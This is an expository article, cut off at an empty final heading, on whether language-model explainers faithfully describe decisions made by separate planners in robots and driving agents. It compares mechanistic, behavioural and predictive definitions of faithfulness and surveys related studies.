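# Faithfulness of language-model explanations of decisions made by a separate planner

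## What is a hybrid agent, and who writes its explanations?

A hybrid agent is an AI system in which one component, the planner, chooses actions, and a language model, the explainer, tells people what the planner chose and why. Robots, driving systems, game-playing programs and agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) can all be hybrid agents. Some planners search through possible moves, some simulate futures with a learned model, and some apply a learned policy, which maps the current situation directly to an action. The explainer does none of this computation, so its account of the decision can be fluent but wrong.

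Suppose a robot reaches a fork where both corridors lead to the same room. The left corridor is 12 m long and has water on the floor, and the right one is 10 m long and dry. The robot goes right, and its explainer outputs "I avoided the wet floor."

Whether the sentence is true depends on the planner. Suppose the planner gives each corridor a score and picks the lower one. If the score is simply the length, the planner compared 12 for left with 10 for right, and the water played no part. If the score counts only water, left scores 1 and right scores 0, so the sentence is correct. If the score is the length plus a penalty of 5 for water, the planner compared 17 with 10, so the water counted, though the length alone would have sent the robot the same way. An onlooker sees the robot turn right in all three cases and finds the sentence convincing each time. The explanation is therefore called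 plausible in every case, but whether it is faithful, meaning accurate about the process that produced the decision, varies.

The explainer could also have made a more modest claim, such as "I will take the right corridor and expect to arrive after 10 m." This is a plan report, which states what the planner will do and the outcome it predicts. "I avoided the wet floor" is a reason, which states why the planner chose this action over others. Anyone can check the plan report by following the robot down the corridor, but that won't show whether the stated reason is correct.

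### The parts of a planner

Many recent planners contain a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from an action. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a probability distribution p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ), which gives the probability of each combination of next state, next observation o and reward r, given the present state s and an action a. The survey stresses that a world model needs to represent only what helps with prediction and control, rather than the whole world.

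Most successful world models work on a latent state, a vector of numbers that represents the situation, which an encoder produces by compressing raw camera images. The survey describes an early system by Ha and Schmidhuber that compressed each 64-by-64-pixel frame into 32 numbers. Training, not an engineer, determines what those numbers mean. Water on the floor might be encoded in one of the 32, in a pattern across many of them that also encodes glare and floor colour, or not at all if it never helped the model predict anything.

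A world model can use each state it predicts as the starting point for its next prediction, producing a sequence of future states called a rollout. Some systems can decode the latent states of a rollout into pictures, but others have no decoder. For example, MuZero, a program that reached superhuman play in Go and chess, predicts rewards, values and moves without reconstructing observations.

The last part is the controller, which outputs motor commands, such as wheel speeds for the robot or steering and acceleration for a car. In some driving systems, a single network maps camera images directly to these commands, so the controller is also the planner.

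### One decision at the fork

Dreamer is the best-known family of agents built around a latent world model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented the third version, which was tested on more than 150 tasks and learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. Suppose an agent of this type drives the robot.

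At each time step, the camera delivers an image xₜ. The agent already holds a memory vector hₜ, which a recurrent network computes from the previous memory, encoding and action: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁). The encoder combines hₜ with the new image to produce a second vector, zₜ, and the two vectors form the latent state. From this state, a network called the actor computes a probability for each possible action. The agent samples one action, such as turning the wheels slightly to the right, and carries it out.

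The agent predicts futures during training, not in any of these steps. Hafner and colleagues write that in use it samples from the actor "without lookahead planning". In training, the world model and the actor start from a stored moment of past experience and generate an imagined rollout of up to 16 steps. At each step a dynamics predictor predicts the next z from the memory alone, with no camera image, the actor picks an action, and another network predicts the reward. A critic network estimates the return, which is the sum of future rewards with each further step discounted by a factor of 0.997, and so accounts for rewards beyond the end of the rollout. If the robot covers half a metre per step, 16 steps take it 8 m, which is short of the end of either corridor, so the critic has to estimate the rewards for the rest of the route. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat a rollout's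 actions if the rollout turns out better than the critic estimated, and less likely if it turns out worse. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which replaces the recurrent network with a transformer but still trains its policy on imagined experience.

So by the time the robot reaches the fork, training on many imagined trips has already encoded its preference for the right corridor in the actor's weights. The return that shaped those weights is a single number. A slip on the wet floor lowers it, and the two extra metres can lower it too. If the explainer writes "I compared both corridors and picked the dry one", that is false whatever role the water had in training, because the robot did not compare the corridors at the fork.

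The agent as described outputs only wheel movements, so someone has to attach an explainer to get a sentence. One option is to run the world model forward from the fork and translate the rollout into language, as Barker and Leonetti (2026) did in *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*. Such a rollout follows the actor's own choices, so it includes the right-hand corridor but not the left one. It can support a report of the agent's plan, but it does not by itself contain a reason for the choice.

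Other planners do simulate possible futures at the moment of decision. Zidan and colleagues name PlaNet and TD-MPC as examples. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) examined a planner that looks five control steps ahead and picks the actions whose predicted states come closest to a target. An explanation that describes such a planner as comparing futures can be true, but it will leave out almost everything the planner computed. According to *LaLa-World* (2026), a standard sampling method for planning, which draws many action sequences and concentrates on the best ones, uses between 4,500 and 54,000 rollouts to complete one trajectory. Listeners don't want to hear about thousands of rollouts, so any explanation of such a decision is a summary, and the choice of what to include can be misleading even if each part is accurate.

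### Four places for the text

The explainer's text can come before the decision and feed into it, or be produced alongside the decision from features that both share. It can also come after the decision, either with access to the planner, meaning that information about the planner's internal state can reach the explainer, or from observed behaviour alone. Timing is measured from the decision, not the agent's movement, so Barker and Leonetti's translator counts as coming after the decision because it translates an existing plan, even though it produces its text before the agent moves.

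*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a driving model from the chip maker NVIDIA, writes its reasoning before it generates a trajectory. It is a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and instructions and outputs vehicle movements. It handles one sequence in a fixed order: camera images, the car's recent motion, written reasoning, then the trajectory for about the next six seconds. Each part is conditioned on all the parts before it, so a robot built this way would have "the left corridor is wet, so go right" in its input when it computed its path. The path could then depend on the sentence, but it might not. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that the reasoning had no measurable influence on the trajectory in Alpamayo 1.5, a model of the same family.

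When an agent produces text alongside the action, neither output has to be computed from the other. *ADAPT* (2023) feeds driving video through one encoder shared by two branches. One branch predicts control signals such as speed and course. The other writes two sentences, one about what the car is doing and one about why, for example that it is accelerating because the lights have turned green. The two branches can use the encoder's features differently. In the robot's case, the text branch might use features that detect water while the action branch uses features that detect distance.

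An explainer given access after the decision may work from written records. In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the records of a planner that builds a tree of possible action sequences and estimates their value by simulation. The model receives the number of visits to each branch, its estimated value and information about risk. If the tree lacks the evidence to answer a user's question, the system expands it. This helps the user, but the new branches played no part in the original decision, so an answer that relies on them describes what the planner would have found had it searched longer.

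An explainer can also have access to the planner's internal signals. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) trained a controller that outputs acceleration and change of course, and a separate network that writes explanations. They tied the explanation network to the controller's attention map, which marks the image regions that can influence the controller's output. They called explanations based on the system's internal state introspective, and those that justify behaviour after the fact rationalizations. They acknowledged that their training sentences complicate this distinction, because the sentences came from people who watched videos of human drivers and wrote as driving instructors would. No one could write a sentence recording what the controller had computed, so the network learned what to say from onlookers, although the attention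 map guided which parts of the image it used.

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) explained an agent's behavior without access to its internals. They fitted a decision tree to the agent's observed states and actions, extracted the chain of rules the tree applied in a particular state, and had a language model put that chain into prose. One of their examples has the same structure as the fork. In a simulated rescue mission, an engineer robot heads east, which fits equally well with a strategy of clearing rubble as soon as possible and one of exploring unvisited rooms first. The trees can separate these strategies because each tree learns from many other moves by the same agent, whereas an explainer that sees only one turn at the fork has much less evidence.

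### When the language model also decides

In some systems, the model that explains the plan is also part of the planner. In *From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a robot's policy proposes several ways of doing a task, such as different grasps on a mug. A Dreamer world model predicts the latent states each proposal would lead to. A vision-language model, which handles images as well as text, then describes the predicted outcomes in words and uses those descriptions to select the plan that best suits the request. If the request is to serve a guest a cup of water, it should not choose a plan that puts the gripper inside the cup.

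In *LaLa-World* the language model does more, replacing the sampling method. It proposes actions in words, the world model returns a cost for each, and the language model revises its proposals, using between 8 and 96 rollouts per trajectory. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) uses "hybrid" for a similar division of labour, in which a small world model predicts what each action would do and a language model chooses. When the language model in these systems explains its part of the decision, this is close to the more familiar case of a language model explaining its own decision. The robot at the fork is the harder case, because its explainer had no part in the choice.

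### Explaining oneself and explaining another system

When a chatbot answers a question and then explains the answer, the same network does both, but the explanation may still be wrong. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether such models have special access to their own inner states. It cites an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour did. It also cites Song and colleagues, who asked models to make judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. A model's stated judgements tracked the probabilities it assigned to sentences no better than other models' judgements did.

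Other work suggests that models do have an advantage in explaining themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) replaced models' explanations of their own answers with explanations by models from other families that had given the same answers. The models' own explanations were more useful for predicting what they would do, even when the outside explainers were stronger. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reached a similar result for models fine-tuned to describe internal computations, and found that an explainer does better the more closely it resembles the model it explains.

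*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) interprets this advantage, in models trained to describe their own internal states, as a result of the architecture rather than evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. A model already computes in its own representational space, whereas explaining a different model requires extra alignment between the two.

Language models may explain their own decisions as well as they do because the decision and the explanation draw on the same representation. If so, hybrid agents lose that advantage, because a separate planner makes the decision. A robot's latent state and a language model's internal vectors come from separate training on different data. Wu and colleagues had to add a layer that maps one into the other, then fine-tune the language model on the result, before it could describe the world model's predictions. Without a connection of this kind, the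 explainer has only the visible scene and its training text to draw on. If a robot avoids a wet floor, the explainer could say it did so because the floor was wet, since that is the usual reason in its training text, even if the planner had a different reason.

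## What makes an explanation of another system's decision faithful?

An explainer that gives the usual reason by default will often convince people, so their approval is poor evidence about how the planner decided. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew the distinction most researchers now use between plausible explanations, which convince people, and faithful ones, which accurately describe the decision process. In their example of plausibility without faithfulness, which resembles a hybrid agent, an extra component trained on human-written explanations writes about a model's decisions. This training favours text that sounds like a person's explanation but does not guarantee faithfulness.

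Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people can't judge faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) calls this kind of usefulness "utility" and treats it as separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

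Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be measured in degrees. Every explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can always find some input where the two differ, and every explanation would fail a yes-or-no standard. For example, an explainer might be faithful enough for decisions about corridors but unreliable for decisions about stairs.

### Four things an explanation can claim

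An explanation often contains both true and false claims. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) uses a language model to narrate the output of a separate method that calculates how much each input contributed to a prediction. The study splits the narration into single claims so that each can be checked against a source. An explanation of a planner's decision can make claims about the action, the expected outcome, the alternatives rejected and the objective served, listed here roughly in order of difficulty.

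"I will take the right corridor" is a claim about the action, so the planner's commands show whether it is true. Checking "I expect to arrive after 10 m" requires a rollout or some other record of what the planner predicted. Following the robot only shows whether it arrives after 10 m, which could happen even if the planner made no predictions.

The explanation "I decided against the left corridor because it is longer" implies that the planner evaluated the left corridor and scored it worse. A tree search leaves records of such evaluations, but a Dreamer-type robot doesn't compare the corridors at the fork.

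The explanation "I am trying to keep my wheels dry" is a claim about the planner's objective, and a single change of direction is consistent with many objectives. If engineers wrote the scoring rule, they can look up the objective there. But when the policy comes from training, even the reward function may not reveal the objective, because the policy may have learned a habit that only coincided with reward during training.

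### The mechanistic definition

On the mechanistic definition, an explanation is faithful if the factors it states mediate the action, so that changing them changes the action. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, give a formal version for driving models that write their reasoning before they act. The policy receives an observation o, writes reasoning steps z₁, …, zₙ and outputs an action a. Their own model has three steps: a description of the scene, a justification for the manoeuvre, and a short command such as "lane keeping" or "turn right". The policy is mechanistically faithful if, for every step k and every replacement text zₖ′,

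p(a | do(zₖ = zₖ′), o, z₁, …, zₖ₋₁) = E[p(a | zₙ)],

where E averages over the later steps zₖ₊₁, …, zₙ that the policy generates from zₖ′. If k is the last step, the right-hand side is simply p(a | zₙ′).

The do() means that an experimenter overwrites step k instead of letting the policy write it. The observation o appears on the left of the equation but not on the right, so the camera image can influence the action only through the text. If someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car must turn right, even though the image that led to "lane keeping" is still in its input.

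Taken literally, the formula is too strict for a working car to satisfy. The words "turn right" don't specify the curve of the road, so the car also needs the image to determine how sharply to steer, which the formula doesn't allow. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong. A more usable version would require the text to determine the manoeuvre and let the image determine the geometry.

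They also describe a car that changes lanes because a fallen tree blocks its path. If the stated reason is faithful, removing the tree should make the car continue straight. This intervention changes the scene, whereas the formula changes the text. A car that ignored its own written reasoning and steered by the image alone would pass the tree test, because the tree caused the lane change, but it would fail the overwriting test.

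### The behavioural definition

The behavioural definition asks only that the observation, the statement and the action be consistent with one another, which a judge can check without intervening on anything. Foutter and colleagues choose pairs (u, v) in which u comes before v, and set R(u, v) = 1 if v is consistent in meaning with u, and 0 otherwise. The score for one trace τ, the record of one decision, is the product over all the chosen pairs:

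F(τ) = ∏ R(u, v).

The score is based on five comparisons: the scene description against the image, the justification against the description, the command against the justification, the trajectory against the command, and the trajectory against the justification. The last is included because the car could obey the command in a way that doesn't fit the stated reason. If any comparison shows an inconsistency, the score is zero.

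Consistency is provably necessary for mechanistic faithfulness, assuming a perfect judge. If each step produces the next, and the action comes only from the text, then each step and the action should follow from what came before. If a car generates text that calls for slowing down and then speeds up, its action can't be based on that text.

Consistency is not sufficient, because a policy can write a flawless explanation and compute its action some other way. Suppose the robot that scores corridors by length alone writes "the left floor is wet, wheels should stay dry, go right" and then goes right. Every pair agrees, but the water had no effect on the choice. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) addresses this problem with two scores. A language model produces an intermediate structure, and a fixed rule computes the decision that structure implies. One score measures how often the model's decision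 matches the rule's. The stricter score also requires a match after the experimenters alter the structure, and a model that bypasses the structure and decides directly from the input would tend to fail it.

The proof of necessity also assumes that the policy uses words in their ordinary sense. A policy that turned left whenever it wrote "right" would depend entirely on its text and still fail the consistency check. Foutter and colleagues rule this out by assuming that each step the policy generates has the intended relation to the previous one. This assumption is reasonable for explanations meant for people, but without it the causal formula doesn't guarantee consistency.

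### The predictive definition

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. Its measure is the normalized simulatability gain (NSG). Let A₀ be the observer's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it. Then

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

If an explanation raises an observer's prediction accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 possible points of error, so the NSG is 0.3. An NSG of 1 means the observer predicts perfectly, 0 means the explanations don't help, and a negative value means they mislead.

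The study evaluated 18 language models on yes-or-no questions from seven datasets, on topics including heart disease, income and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a similar question, first without the explanation and then with it. For most datasets, the similar question described a real record that differed from the original in at most two features, such as the patient's age. There were 7,000 such pairs of questions.

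Every model's explanations improved the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. This is an NSG of 11% to 36.5%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the observers' mistakes. The average NSG was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6% on the moral dilemmas. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. It swerved when the researchers swapped the genders, which a consistency check on the first answer alone would not have revealed.

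A perfect score is impossible if the model answers inconsistently. For Qwen3-32B, even an observer who knew its most likely answer to every question would have scored only 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for its explanations. Scores for a planner that samples its actions would be limited in the same way.

The definition is popular partly because it needs no access to the model's internals. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) adopts NSG for that reason. Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test with human observers as well as language models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*

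An explanation can improve predictions without reporting the decision process. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, when outside models with no access to the original computation wrote the explanations, the NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points, from averages between 30% and 36%. About nine-tenths of the predictive value remained. At least on these tasks, then, a well-informed outsider can supply most of the information that the score measures.

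*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in tests where language models predict a classifier's outputs. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70% given only the task and the category names, so they hardly needed explanations. NSG subtracts this sort of baseline. But when the researchers replaced the category names with labels such as "Class 1", the best-scoring "explanation" only revealed which label stood for which category, which improved predictions without describing how the classifier worked.

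### Four hard cases

Suppose the explainer sees only the wet floor and writes "I avoided the wet floor", and the planner happens to score corridors by water alone. The sentence is true by luck. The water did determine the choice, the sentence fits the scene and the turn, and it helps a listener predict what the robot will do at other wet corridors. But if engineers swap in the planner that counts only length, the robot still turns right and the explainer writes the same sentence, which is now false. A sentence can therefore be faithful even though the explainer that produced it is unreliable. Testing the explainer requires changing the planner's reasons while keeping its behaviour the same, and checking whether the text changes.

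A summary may also omit a minor cause. The planner that adds a penalty of 5 for water scores left at 17 and right at 10. Water accounts for 5 points of the difference and length for 2, but "I avoided the wet floor" leaves out the length. If the water were removed, left would score 12 and the robot would still go right. If the water stayed but both routes were 10 m long, left would score 15 and the robot would again go right. A strict mechanistic test based only on the action would therefore imply that neither factor mattered. Because a test based on the scores reveals both, the mechanistic definition should be applied to the scores as well as the final choice for planners that compute scores.

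Leaving out corridor length doesn't harm predictions until length outweighs water in the robot's decision. If the dry corridor were 18 m long and the wet one 12 m, the robot would take the wet one, but a listener who had heard only about the wet floor would expect it to take the dry one.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that leaves out a cause is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. They studied a common test that plants a hint in a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and counts the model's written reasoning as unfaithful if the hint changes the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it. At least 80% of cases failed this test. Yet many of the same reasoning texts, over half for some models, passed two other faithfulness tests, which delete the reasoning or make the model unlearn steps of it.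 When the researchers sampled 16 reasoning texts per question, one model mentioned the professor at least once about 90% of the time. Extra samples made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or visual marks.

The distinction is sound, but these results only partly support its use here. The test counts only cases where the planted hint changed the answer, so the hints were not minor causes. A user also normally reads one explanation, not 16. An explanation can fairly omit the corridor's length when it contributed 2 points out of 7, but omitting the deciding factor is misleading even if the rest is accurate.

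An explanation can also predict behaviour perfectly while describing the wrong computation. If the longer corridor in a building is always the wet one, "it avoids water" correctly predicts every turn of a robot that chooses corridors based only on length. An experimenter could expose the error by drying the floor, but a test that uses only cases from the building's records could not. The realistic comparisons in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* have the same limitation, because they use real data and so cannot distinguish between reasons that always occur together in it.

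More varied test cases would not always help. One planner might add up the corridor lengths at each junction, while another learned the same choices in training and now applies them directly. "I compared the lengths" is true only of the first, but the two agree at every junction, so only evidence from inside the planner can tell them apart. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many existing tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They did not defend this assumption, and these two planners are a counterexample.

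The last case is a faithful report of a mistaken world model. Suppose the robot's latent state doesn't separate water from glare, and the left floor is dry but shiny. The world model predicts a slip, the planner goes right, and the explainer writes "I avoided the wet floor". As a statement about the corridor, this is false. As a report of what the planner computed, it is close to right, and it would help a listener predict how the robot treats shiny floors. A behavioural check would reject it, since a judge comparing the text with the image would see a dry floor. So in practice the check can fail an explanation precisely because it reports the planner's error accurately. "The planner predicted that the left floor would be slippery" avoids the problem, because it makes no claim about the floor itself. (Whether the unqualified sentence is also dishonest is a separate question.)

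This wording is needed even when a system has a good track record. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model still doesn't show that the world works the way the model does. For example, a robot might never slip because it avoids shiny floors, which are always wet in its building. A faithful explanation would show that the robot relies on shine, but it wouldn't show that shine makes floors slippery.

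### Is the mechanistic definition too strict for a reporter?

An explainer that writes after the decision automatically fails the formula of Foutter and colleagues, because changing its explanation doesn't change what the robot does. By that standard, even an exact printout of the planner's scores would be unfaithful, which can't be correct. The formula suits policies that are supposed to act on their written reasoning, but not explainers that describe a decision already made. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) quotes a definition by Camburu that fits these explainers better. Camburu defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation describes the decision-making process of a "target model", so an explanation can be faithful without having influenced the decision.

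The causal test is still useful, but the experimenter should change the factor the explanation names rather than the explanation itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues that did this. They asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their analysis suggested that the model internally represented Texas before answering "Austin". When they replaced that representation with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The researchers' explanation had no influence on the model's answer, but the intervention could have shown that the explanation was wrong.

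Even a successful intervention may not show that the description is right. Šekrst and Geld discuss a method that translates a model's internal vectors into English. In one case, its output described the model as believing it was being tested. Several interventions confirmed that some internal state distinguished tests from real use, but a state that merely registered artificial-looking prompts would have responded in the same way. Likewise, an engineer might switch off part of the robot's latent state and find that it no longer avoids the left corridor. That shows the state affects the robot's choice, but not whether "water" or "glare" is the right word for it. To find out, the engineer would have to try floors that are wet but dull and floors that are dry but shiny.

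A faithful explainer's text must also depend on the planner's reasons. If engineers set the water penalty to zero at the original fork, the robot still goes right, but the explainer should stop mentioning water. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) distinguishes what a language model's decision depends on, which can be tested by editing the written reasoning, from what produces the explanation once the answer is fixed.

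Ambsdorf's experiments show how an explainer can fail this condition even when it is connected to the decider. In the system he studied, one module answers questions about images and another explains the answers. The explaining module also received the question and the predicted answer directly, so it could build a reason from those and make little use of the answering module's internal features. When he removed these extra inputs, the explanation and the answer relied on more similar parts of the text in one dataset. He found no such improvement for the images in that dataset, or for either text or images in a second dataset.

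The zero-penalty test is even harder for an explainer with no access to the planner's internals. The scene and the robot's turn at the fork are the same before and after the engineers set the penalty to zero, so the explainer has no evidence there that it should stop mentioning water. It would need to have watched the robot at other junctions, where a planner without the penalty takes a different route.

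## Can an explainer that sees only behaviour be faithful?

An explainer that sees only the situation and the action can be right about why a planner acted, but only as far as these reveal the reason. If it observes many decisions, it can learn how the planner tends to choose. But when two reasons would have led to the same choice, it has to guess which one applied.

### The independence argument

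Let S be the situation, meaning the two corridors with their lengths and the water on the floor. Let A be the action, Z the planner's internal state (including its scoring rule or network weights), and N the explainer's text. The argument has three premises:

- The reason for the choice is a fact about Z. Whether the robot avoided water depends on how its planner scores corridors.
- The explainer computes N from S and A, using its own weights and some randomness in choosing words.
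- The explainer's weights and randomness contain no information about this particular planner beyond what S and A show.

It follows that once S and A are fixed, changing Z makes no difference to the text:

p(N | S, A, Z) = p(N | S, A).

In the notation of information theory, I(N; Z | S, A) = 0, where I is mutual information, a measure of how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A value of zero means that someone who has the same evidence and interprets it as well as possible learns nothing more about the planner from the explanation.

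The explanation can still be true. Suppose the dry corridor is 18 m long and the wet one 12 m. A planner that minimises only length takes the wet corridor, and one that minimises only water takes the dry one. If these are the only two possible planners, the robot's turn reveals the reason, and an explainer can be right every time. The mutual information is still zero because the explanation adds nothing to what the turn already reveals.

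At the original fork, where the dry corridor is also the shorter one, both planners go right. If R is the true reason, the probability that the explainer names it is

Σᵣ p(N = r | S, A) · p(R = r | S, A) ≤ maxᵣ p(R = r | S, A),

because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. Suppose that 30% of the planners that might be driving the robot avoid water and 70% choose the shorter corridor. An explainer that always outputs "I avoided the wet floor" is right 30% of the time. One that always names the length is right 70% of the time, and no explainer limited to S and A can do better. Varying the answer doesn't help either. An explainer that names water 30% of the time and length 70% of the time is right in only 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% of cases.

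Nobody gives a language model these percentages, so if it defaults to the usual reason, it could easily give the answer that is right 30% of the time.

The third premise is the easiest to reject. If engineers fine-tune the explainer on records of this robot, or put its earlier trips in the prompt, the explainer also has evidence from a history H. The same argument then applies with H added to S and A, but the limit on accuracy may be much higher. A detailed recording of a single trip can also help, since a video of the robot braking beside the puddle is better evidence than the log entry "went right". The argument does not apply to an explainer that can read the planner's scores.

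### What more observations can settle

Suppose engineers dry the floor and send the robot back to the fork. A planner that scores length still goes right with probability 0.95, allowing for occasional errors. A planner that scores only water now has no preference, so it goes right with probability 0.5. If the robot goes right, Bayes' rule gives

p(length | right) = (0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.665 / 0.815 ≈ 0.82.

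If it goes left,

p(length | left) = (0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.035 / 0.185 ≈ 0.19.

The best explainer would now cite length after a right turn and water after a left turn. It would be correct about 82% of the time, up from 70% before the extra trip.

Further trips over the dry floor soon make the answer nearly certain. Each right turn multiplies the odds for length by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, and each left turn multiplies them by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. Nine right turns and one left turn give odds of about 75 to 1 for length, while five of each give about 1,700 to 1 for water. But a thousand more trips past the original wet fork would not help, because both planners go right there every time. The explainer needs to see varied situations, and the robot's normal work may not provide them.

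Varied trips can also show how much the water matters. The planner that adds a penalty of 5 for water gives a wet 12 m corridor a score of 17, so it takes a dry corridor shorter than 17 m but not a longer one. An observer who finds this 17 m threshold can infer that the robot treats water like five extra metres, and that it would still have gone right at the original fork without the water. If a planner applies the same rule on every trip, its behaviour elsewhere is evidence about what a particular decision depended on.

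This no longer works if the rule varies for reasons nobody can see. Suppose a robot avoids water on 30% of its trips and minimises length on the other 70%, depending on an internal estimate of its tyres' grip. At the fork with an 18 m dry corridor and a 12 m wet one, the robot's turn shows which rule it used, so a long record establishes the 30–70 split. But at the original fork both rules send the robot right, so the best guess about which rule it used on a given trip is correct only 70% of the time, however long the record. The observer knows the robot's disposition, meaning how it tends to choose across situations, but not whether water or length decided that particular turn.

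An explainer that sees only behaviour cannot distinguish between planners that always act alike, however many trips it observes. For example, it cannot tell a planner that adds up corridor lengths at each junction from one that learned the same choices in training.

### Explaining as if a person had acted

Some early explainers did not try to recover the planner's reasons. *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) proposed explaining an agent's behaviour as if a human had behaved that way. Twelve people thought aloud while playing Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river by jumping between logs. This produced 225 moves paired with explanations. The researchers turned these into rules for generating similar sentences, with the rule for each sentence depending on the move and the situations before and after it. A neural network then learned to write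 the sentences.

Ehsan and colleagues described this as translating the agent's internal representation into language, but that representation consisted of the frog's coordinates and the board layout, not the values or weights behind the agent's choice. The network was therefore almost exactly the kind of explainer considered in the independence argument. On three maps, its sentences matched the correct rule 69% to 80% of the time, compared with 17% to 20% for always using the most common rule. This score measures how well the network learned the rules derived from human players. The test examples were possible moves in the game, so the score would have been the same regardless of the agent's reasons.

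In a second experiment, 53 people watched three robots make the same moves. One gave humanlike reasons, one announced each move without a reason, and one displayed only utility values, the kind of number a reinforcement-learning agent compares when it acts. For satisfaction, participants most often ranked the robot that gave humanlike reasons first and the one that displayed numbers last, although the numbers were the closest to a record of the decision. Ehsan and colleagues wrote that rationalizations need not reflect the true decision process, and that they gave up some accuracy for speed and ease of understanding.

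The follow-up study *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) shows how much such text can affect how people see a planner. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues collected more than 2,000 explained moves from 60 players and trained two versions of the explainer, one given only a 7-by-7 window around the frog and the other given the whole board. In a first test with 128 people, both versions' explanations scored higher than randomly chosen ones for confidence, human-likeness, justification and understandability.

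Another 65 people then compared the two versions directly. Forty-eight had more confidence in the agent when its explanations came from the whole-board version, and 15 preferred the version with the small window. Participants described the whole-board agent as thinking ahead and the other as short-sighted. But the moves were the same in both cases, so the apparent difference in foresight came entirely from the explainer's input. The ratings also could not have measured faithfulness to an artificial planner, because human players had chosen the moves.

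Ehsan and colleagues also found that a simple reinforcement-learning agent could learn to play well from a limited window. If someone attached the whole-board explainer to that agent, the text could give a distant log as the reason for a jump even though the agent had no information about it. Going by the study's results, many listeners would prefer that explanation.

### The human parallel

The 2017 study justified rationalization partly by comparison with people, who may lack full conscious access to their reasons and may make up plausible ones when asked. The classic evidence is Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 paper *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one study, shoppers choosing between four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the rightmost pair. They cited the stockings' quality, and almost all of them denied that position had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson argued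 that people often explain their choices by applying common beliefs about what causes such choices. Part of their evidence was that outsiders who only heard a description of a situation often gave the same reasons as the people in it. On this view, a person explaining a choice is in much the same position as an explainer that sees only S and A.

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues found a more dramatic case in patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons had disconnected to treat epilepsy. They showed a snowy scene to one patient's right hemisphere and a chicken claw to his left hemisphere. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, pointed to a picture of a shovel. His speech depended on his left hemisphere, which had not received the snowy scene, and he explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga attributed such explanations to an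 "interpreter" in the left hemisphere that makes sense of behaviour after the fact.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson's claim, as stated, was hard to test. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers may have described their decisions correctly. If the shoppers looked at the stockings from left to right and kept the latest pair unless it seemed worse, they were comparing quality, and position mattered only because it set the order. The split-brain evidence comes from a few patients with an unusual injury, so it shows that people can sincerely invent reasons, but not how often they normally do. The parallel with hybrid agents is also incomplete, because people may have partial access to their own reasons, whereas an explainer that sees only behaviour has no access to the planner's.

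### Learning the policy from its behaviour

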